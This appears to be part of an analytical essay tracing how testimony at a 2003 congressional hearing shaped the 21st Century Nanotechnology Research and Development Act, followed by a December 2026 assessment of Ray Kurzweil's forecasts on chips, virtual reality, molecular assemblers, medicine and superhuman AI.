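The committee met to amend H.R. 766 on 1 May 2003. Sherman and Chris Bell, a Texas Democrat who had praised Colvin's research centre at the hearing, proposed reserving at least five percent of the money for research on societal and ethical implications. The committee's version of the bill authorised $2.36 billion over three years, so the minimum would have been about $118 million. Sherman called nanotechnology "every bit as explosive as nuclear technology", according to Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House* (2003). Members argued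 over whether Congress should fix an amount at all, then rejected the amendment.

The House Committee on Science's official account of the meeting, *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), lists what happened to the other proposals. The committee rejected an amendment by Eddie Bernice Johnson, a Texas Democrat, that would have required citizens' panels. It accepted Wu's amendment for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible, and Sherman's proposal that research on societal concerns cover the possible development of non-human intelligence. Sherman and Bell also persuaded the committee to require annual figures on agencies' spending on societal research, as a partial substitute for the five percent.

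Sherman won one more amendment, for a study of safe nanotechnology. The study's topics included self-replicating machines, their release into natural environments, encryption, defensive technologies and "human brain extenders". Kurzweil's prepared statement covers all of these and uses some of the same terms, so Sherman or his staff probably drew on it. But the committee's account does not credit Kurzweil, and some of the topics could have come directly from the Foresight guidelines.

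### What reached the Act

The House passed the bill on 7 May by 405 votes to 19, according to the National Institutes of Health's summary, *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*. House and Senate negotiators then agreed on a common text, which the Senate passed on 18 November and the House on 20 November, as Semiconductor Digest's *U.S. House sends nanotechnology bill to Bush for expected signature* (2003) reported. It became law on 3 December as the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (U.S. Congress, 2003) and authorised nearly $3.7 billion over four years.

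| Request at the hearing | Committee, 1 May 2003 | Act, 3 December 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed share of the budget for societal research (Kurzweil, Colvin) | Rejected | No fixed share |
| More spending on defences (Kurzweil) | One topic in a safety study | One topic in a safety study |
| Citizens' panels (Winner) | Rejected | Named as one option |
| Feasibility review of molecular manufacturing (Peterson) | Accepted | Replaced by a study of molecular self-assembly |

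From the start, the bill included a research programme on societal concerns, an outside advisory committee and regular reviews by the National Academy of Sciences, so none of these resulted from the witnesses' testimony.

The best evidence that the hearing made a difference is Winner's proposal for citizens' panels. On 9 May he wrote to Talbott that it had got into the House bill, "much to everybody's surprise". The committee had rejected the idea eight days earlier, so supporters probably added it on the House floor, where further amendments were allowed. The Loka Institute, a nonprofit group, had promoted such panels for years, so Winner was not their only advocate. Winner had mentioned consensus conferences in his closing remarks, and the Act calls for regular public discussions through "citizens' panels, consensus conferences, and educational events, as appropriate". This wording let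 officials hold educational events without ever convening a panel.

The Act required a study, but of a different question from the one Peterson had wanted studied. In molecular self-assembly, molecules join into a structure on their own, as they do in a soap bubble or a cell membrane. Molecular manufacturing would use machines to put them in place. The House version would have directed the Academy to seek a consensus on whether molecular manufacturing was feasible and, if so, to estimate when it might be commercial and recommend a research agenda. The Act required the Academy to study only whether self-assembly was feasible for making materials and devices at the molecular scale.

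The Act met Colvin's concerns about the environment more fully in its stated aims than in its funding provisions. It named environmental concerns and required the new research centres to address them. It kept the annual spending figures but did not adopt her request that agencies separate studies of environmental harm from environmental applications. The Environmental Protection Agency's authorisation for 2005 was $5.5 million, about 0.7 percent of the total. Colvin had also said that advisory panels must include social and environmental scientists. The Act required members qualified in research, commerce "or" societal concerns, so a panel could comply without any such scientists.

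The safety study kept most of Sherman's topics, including self-replication, encryption and defensive technologies. Kurzweil therefore got his subjects onto an official list, but the Act provided no money for defences and required no relinquishment, broad or narrow.

The Act's most unusual provision required the programme to consider the possible use of nanotechnology in developing "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". The provision came from Sherman's amendment and was probably influenced by Kurzweil, whose writing Sherman had cited when he asked his question in April. Sherman had read Kurzweil before the hearing, so he might have proposed the amendment even without the testimony. Fisher and Mahajan suggested that the clause could be read as either a sensible precaution against an uncertain but very serious possibility or an empty concession to fears that legislators considered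 irrational. They found the same ambiguity in the Act as a whole, which required agencies both to speed up the deployment of nanotechnology and to consider its social effects while developing it, but gave no guidance for when the two conflicted.

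## How the forecasts stand in December 2026

A fair test of Kurzweil's forecasts uses his own wording and the latest date it allows, so a forecast for the 2020s has until the end of 2029. A forecast is met if people can do what he described. It is missed if the date passed before they could, even if they managed it later, and partly met if a large part of the claim has come true. The other forecasts are not yet due, though the prospects for some are already fairly clear.

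| Forecast | Date | Standing | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual reality for sight and hearing, in glasses | 2010 | Missed | Good headsets came in 2016, and glasses still show small images |
| End of Moore's law | 2019 | Partly met | Transistors still get denser, but more slowly |
| Three-dimensional molecular computing dominant | 2010s | Missed | Silicon is still dominant |
| Defences against self-replicating nanotechnology needed | Late 2010s | Missed | No artificial nanoscale replicator can spread outside a laboratory |
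| Most technology is nanotechnology | 2020s | Partly met | True of chips, but not of most other things |
| Computers with more capacity than a brain | 2020s | Met | Supercomputers exceed his estimate for the brain |
| A reverse-engineered brain | 2020s | Not yet due, very unlikely | Scientists have mapped the wiring of a fly's brain |
| Products for pennies per pound | 2020s | Not yet due, very unlikely | Nobody has built an assembler |
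| Lasting health | 2020s | Not yet due, very unlikely | Life expectancy has risen only slightly |
| Intelligence beyond any human's | 2029 | Not yet due, plausible | AI leads in some fields but not in all |
| Virtual reality for all the senses | 2030 | Not yet due, very unlikely | Brain implants reach far too few nerve cells |
| Nanobots in the bloodstream feasible | 2033 | Not yet due, unlikely | The smallest programmable robots are much larger than blood cells |
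| Machine intelligence far ahead of biological | Before 2050 | Not yet due, plausible | Depends on progress in AI |

All four forecasts whose dates have passed were at least partly wrong. Most of the others depend either on molecular nanotechnology, which has advanced slowly, or on AI, which has advanced quickly.

### Chips and computing power

Judging by the names of chip-making processes, Kurzweil was almost exactly right about how fast electronics would shrink. Intel introduced its 90-nanometre process around the end of 2003. At Kurzweil's rate, a factor of 5.6 per decade, 90 nanometres would shrink about 44-fold in 22 years, to 2 nanometres. By the end of 2025, Taiwan's TSMC was starting to produce "2 nm" chips, and Intel had its 18A process, whose name suggests 18 angstroms, or 1.8 nanometres.

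But since roughly the 22- and 28-nanometre generations, these names have not matched any dimension on the chip, according to All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap*. EDACafe (2020) describes how they drifted. In the early 1990s the industry's roadmap named each generation after the metal half-pitch, which is half the distance from one wire to the next in the tightest layer of wiring. The half-pitch was then about the same as the length of the gate, the part of a transistor that switches the current. Marketing departments wanted smaller numbers, so companies began averaging the two figures, and some later used the gate length alone.

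Engineers can gauge size better by the metal pitch and the gate pitch, the distance between neighbouring gates. *The Node Is Nonsense* explains that multiplying the two gives a good estimate of the smallest area a transistor can take up. The figures for 18A come from Tom's Hardware's *Intel details 18A process technology*.

| Measure | Intel 90 nm (2003) | Intel 18A (2025) | Actual shrinkage | 2025 size at Kurzweil's rate |
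|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 260 nm | 50 nm | 5.2 times | 5.9 nm |
| Metal pitch | 220 nm | 32 nm | 6.9 times | 5.0 nm |

It therefore took 22 years to achieve about the shrinkage that Kurzweil expected in ten. The estimated transistor area fell about 36-fold, but doubling density every two years would have required a reduction of about 2,000-fold. Designers made up some of the difference by rearranging circuits, but the pitches have nearly stopped shrinking. Intel has used a gate pitch of 50 nanometres for three generations and is keeping it for 18A-P, the next version. TSMC's first "3 nm" process had a gate pitch of 45 nanometres, which WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* (2023) called the tightest that any manufacturer had reported.

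Some parts of a modern transistor are only a few nanometres thick, so chips are nanotechnology in the near-term sense. But Kurzweil's claim was about most technology. He applied the same rate of shrinkage to mechanical devices, and most pumps and motors are still about as big as they were in 2003.

He was also too optimistic about price. He told the committee that information technologies generally double in price-performance every year. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* examined 470 graphics processors from 2006 to 2021, the kind of chip companies use to train most AI models. It found a doubling time of about 2.5 years. At that rate, computing speed per dollar grew by a factor of about 70 over those 15 years, compared with about 33,000 if it had doubled annually.

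Progress has been faster since then. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* estimates that the performance AI chips deliver per dollar improved by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a plausible range of 36% to 66%. At 49% a year, it doubles every 1.7 years. By the end of 2025, a dollar bought about 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second. If each of Kurzweil's calculations counts as an eight-bit operation, $1,000 bought a little under one percent of the computing power he estimated for the brain, whereas his formula implied that it would buy roughly all of it by 2023.

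The American supercomputer Frontier exceeded 10¹⁸ calculations a second in 2022, about 50 times Kurzweil's estimate for one human brain. The forecast in his testimony did not include a price, so it has been met, although nobody knows how much computing a brain does.

AI companies have made up for the slower fall in prices by spending more. In Epoch AI's data, quarterly spending on AI chips rose from about $4 billion in early 2023 to about $60 billion at the end of 2025, while performance per dollar grew only by a factor of two and a half. This partly supports Kurzweil, who had argued that people would invest more in a technology as it became more useful. But spending can't keep growing that fast for long. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a similar pattern in the cost of using AI models. The price of a given level of performance was falling, but the cost of running the tests that measure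 performance had stayed flat or risen, because the models were larger and did more reasoning.

Kurzweil expected carbon nanotube circuits to replace flat silicon chips in the 2010s, but they have stayed in the laboratory. A Stanford team built a simple nanotube computer with 178 transistors in 2013, and an MIT team built a processor with more than 14,000 in 2019. The largest silicon processors have over 100 billion transistors.

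Kurzweil was closer to the truth in predicting that chips would be built upwards. Samsung began mass-producing flash memory with 24 stacked layers in 2013, and manufacturers now stack more than 300. AI processors also rely on stacks of memory chips. But these are silicon devices, and the transistors that do the calculating still mostly lie in a single layer. Stacking those transistors directly on top of one another is still at the research stage. SemiWiki reported that Intel has demonstrated a basic circuit of this kind with a gate pitch of 45 nanometres.

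### Virtual reality

In 2010 shoppers could buy the Vuzix VR920, a headset that showed 640 by 480 pixels to each eye and had to be connected to a computer by cable. It fell far short of the glasses and contact lenses Kurzweil had described. Oculus and HTC began selling much better headsets in 2016. Apple's Vision Pro (2024) comes fairly close to full immersion for sight and hearing, but it cost $3,499 at launch, has a separate battery and is much bulkier than glasses.

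Meta's Ray-Ban Display, on sale since September 2025, looks much more like what Kurzweil had in mind. It shows a small image to one eye but works with a phone, so the user still needs a separate computer. Contact lenses with displays are further behind. Mojo Vision, a California company, built a prototype but stopped developing it in January 2023. Immersion arrived about six years late, and the convenient form he predicted has still not arrived.

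Kurzweil's forecast for 2030 requires devices placed beside the nerve connections from all the senses. Surgeons first put an implant from Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-interface company, into a person in January 2024. The implant has about 1,000 electrodes, whereas a single optic nerve has about a million fibres.

### The argument over assemblers

The best-known debate about molecular nanotechnology appeared in a chemistry magazine two days before the nanotechnology bill became law. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced four letters between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon.

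Smalley argued in 2001 that assemblers were impossible for two reasons. To control a chemical reaction, a machine would need to hold every atom involved, but its fingers would be made of atoms too and would be too fat to fit in the space. The fingers would also be too sticky, because an atom would bond to the finger holding it and stay there.

Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He said an assembler would position whole reactive molecules, much as enzymes do, and the atoms within each molecule would stay attached to their neighbours.

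Smalley then asked what sort of chemistry this would be. If the machine used enzymes, it would need water and could not make anything unstable in water. Living things can't make steel or a crystal of silicon. If the machine worked without water, it would need a kind of chemistry that chemists had failed to find for centuries.

In his second letter, Drexler described a factory that would use conveyors and positioning arms, rather than enzymes or roaming nanobots, to bring molecules together repeatedly in the right orientation. It would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping other molecules apart. He cited calculations that suitable reactions could run a million times a second, as reliably as a computer's switches. Engineers could develop such a factory in stages, first using self-assembling molecules to build simple machines in liquid, then using those machines to build more precise ones.

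Smalley was unconvinced. He wrote that pushing two molecules together produces a reaction, but usually not the desired one, because the atoms have to move along a particular path in many dimensions at once. He thought position alone could control very few reactions. He also accused Drexler of scaring children with stories about self-replicating nanobots.

Drexler won the argument about fingers, since Smalley's original objection did not apply to his design. But Smalley was right that the important issue was which reactions would work, and Drexler had calculations but no experiments. Smalley went too far when he treated the lack of a working strategy as an implicit admission that the idea was impossible. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, Kurzweil (2003) sided with Drexler and predicted that by the 2020s molecular assembly would help overcome poverty, pollution and disease.

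The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) gave a more neutral judgment. The Act had called only for a review of molecular self-assembly, which the reviewers found feasible for making materials such as membranes and simple devices such as medical sensors. They also chose to look at molecular manufacturing, so Peterson got part of the review she had requested.

The reviewers explained that self-assembly is limited because it has no way to correct errors, so the chance of a fault grows with the number of parts. If each joint has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, a device with a million joints comes out perfect about 37% of the time, and one with ten million joints about once in 22,000 attempts. Complex products therefore need an additional process to catch mistakes.

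The National Research Council left open whether Drexler's proposals were feasible, so its review does not support the consensus on feasibility that Kurzweil had claimed. Drexler's arguments used accepted science, but many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated, and a computer model can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to build it. The reviewers concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of his proposed factories, and they favoured funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations. The Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* emphasised the support for experiments.

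### What researchers can build now

Machines made of DNA come closest to the first stage of Drexler's plan, though they are still far from a factory for ordinary products. Researchers design DNA strands that fold into chosen shapes, including hinges, arms and motors. In 2023 a team that included New York University researchers described DNA machines that fold and align smaller DNA pieces into copies of themselves. This is artificial self-replication, but it could not get out of control as people feared in 2003, because the machines work only in a liquid stocked with prepared parts while someone supplies cycles of heat and ultraviolet light. In January 2025 a team at the University of Stuttgart reported DNA devices that reshape artificial cell membranes and open channels in them.

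Other researchers place individual atoms. The 2006 review described an Australian group that had put single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a silicon crystal. By 2025 Silicon Quantum Computing, a company that grew out of this work, had used phosphorus atoms in silicon to build a quantum processor with 11 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. The process has the precision Drexler wanted, but it is extremely slow and works for only a few materials.

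Medical robots are still far from Kurzweil's nanobots. In November 2025, a team at ETH Zurich reported using magnets outside the body to steer magnetic, drug-carrying capsules through the blood vessels of pigs. The capsules are much larger than blood cells. A month later, researchers at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan described a swimming robot about 0.3 millimetres long with its own computer. A red blood cell is about one-fortieth that length, so even at Kurzweil's rate of shrinkage, it would take another two decades to make the robot that small.

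Kurzweil's forecasts for biology have held up better, and AI has largely solved the protein-folding problem that Wu raised at the hearing. In 2020 AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicted the shapes of most test proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them. Kurzweil was right that computing would solve the problem, but he had expected supercomputers to simulate the folding, whereas AlphaFold learned from proteins whose shapes were already known.

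David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with two of AlphaFold's developers, designs proteins that do not exist in nature. In 2025 his group reported new enzymes designed with AI. This work supports Peterson's argument that engineers can choose molecules for their predictability, and it may provide better tools for building molecular machines. But the enzymes work in water, so Smalley's objection still applies to them.

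None of this has made lasting health attainable. Life expectancy in the United States rose from about 77 years in 2003 to about 79 in 2024.

### An intelligence beyond any human's

Kurzweil's answer of 26 years gives a date of April 2029. Whether he is right depends on what Sherman meant by an intelligence that "surpasses any known human intelligence". Sherman was worried about a successor to humanity, so he clearly meant more than superiority in one field, which a computer had achieved before the forecast, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997.

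Mathematics is a much harder test than chess because it requires new ideas. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859. "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that he had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day after several independent checks ("Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis", November 2026). Alpöge says he guided the approach until Claude overtook him near the end (Zvi Mowshowitz, "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis", November 2026), so this is not quite a case of a machine outdoing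 every human on its own.

If the standard is surpassing the best humans in every field, AI has not reached it. In "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?" (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. None of them did any task to the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the most important findings. However, the tasks all came from one organisation's work, and two of the models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

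The AI Futures Project's "Q3.5 Timelines Update" (November 2026) gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. It relies mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one leading company. The group has published fast scenarios before, and other forecasters may well be more cautious. Still, Kurzweil's date looks fairly conservative against that range, though most people in 2003 would have called it wildly optimistic.

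Sherman also asked when a branch of nanotechnology would produce this intelligence. AI runs on chips with features well under 100 nanometres, so it counts as a product of nanotechnology in the near-term sense, but molecular nanotechnology has contributed nothing to it.

AI developers also did not follow the route Kurzweil expected, which was to copy the brain's methods. Today's models are neural networks, which are loosely inspired by brain cells, but their abilities come mostly from training on enormous amounts of text and other data, and then practicing on tasks. In 2024, neuroscientists published the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram does not by itself explain how a brain thinks.

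If Kurzweil's date turns out to be right, it will be partly for reasons he didn't give. Computing did have to become much cheaper, as he said, but its price fell more slowly than he predicted, companies spent far more than he assumed, and nobody had to understand the brain first.

### Kurzweil's later dates

Kurzweil has hardly changed his forecast for AI. In 2002, a year before the hearing, he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that before the end of 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test by convincing judges in conversation that it is human. *The Singularity Is Nearer*, his 2024 book, keeps that date. It also keeps 2045 for what he calls the Singularity, when he expects people to have merged with AI and multiplied their intelligence a millionfold. He expects nanobots to connect brains to computers during the 2030s, which roughly matches the 30 years he gave Congress.

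Kurzweil has pushed back his health forecast and made it more modest. In 2003 he expected the technologies of the 2020s to keep people healthy indefinitely. In a lecture at MIT in October 2025, he said that by about 2032 medical progress would give people back a year of life expectancy for each year they lived.

Kurzweil told the Guardian in June 2024 that he stood by his 2029 date for human-level AI, which he defined as matching the most skilled people in most respects. But he said AI might need a few more years to surpass them at some things, such as writing Oscar-winning screenplays. On the strictest reading of Sherman's question, he now expects his forecast to come true slightly late.
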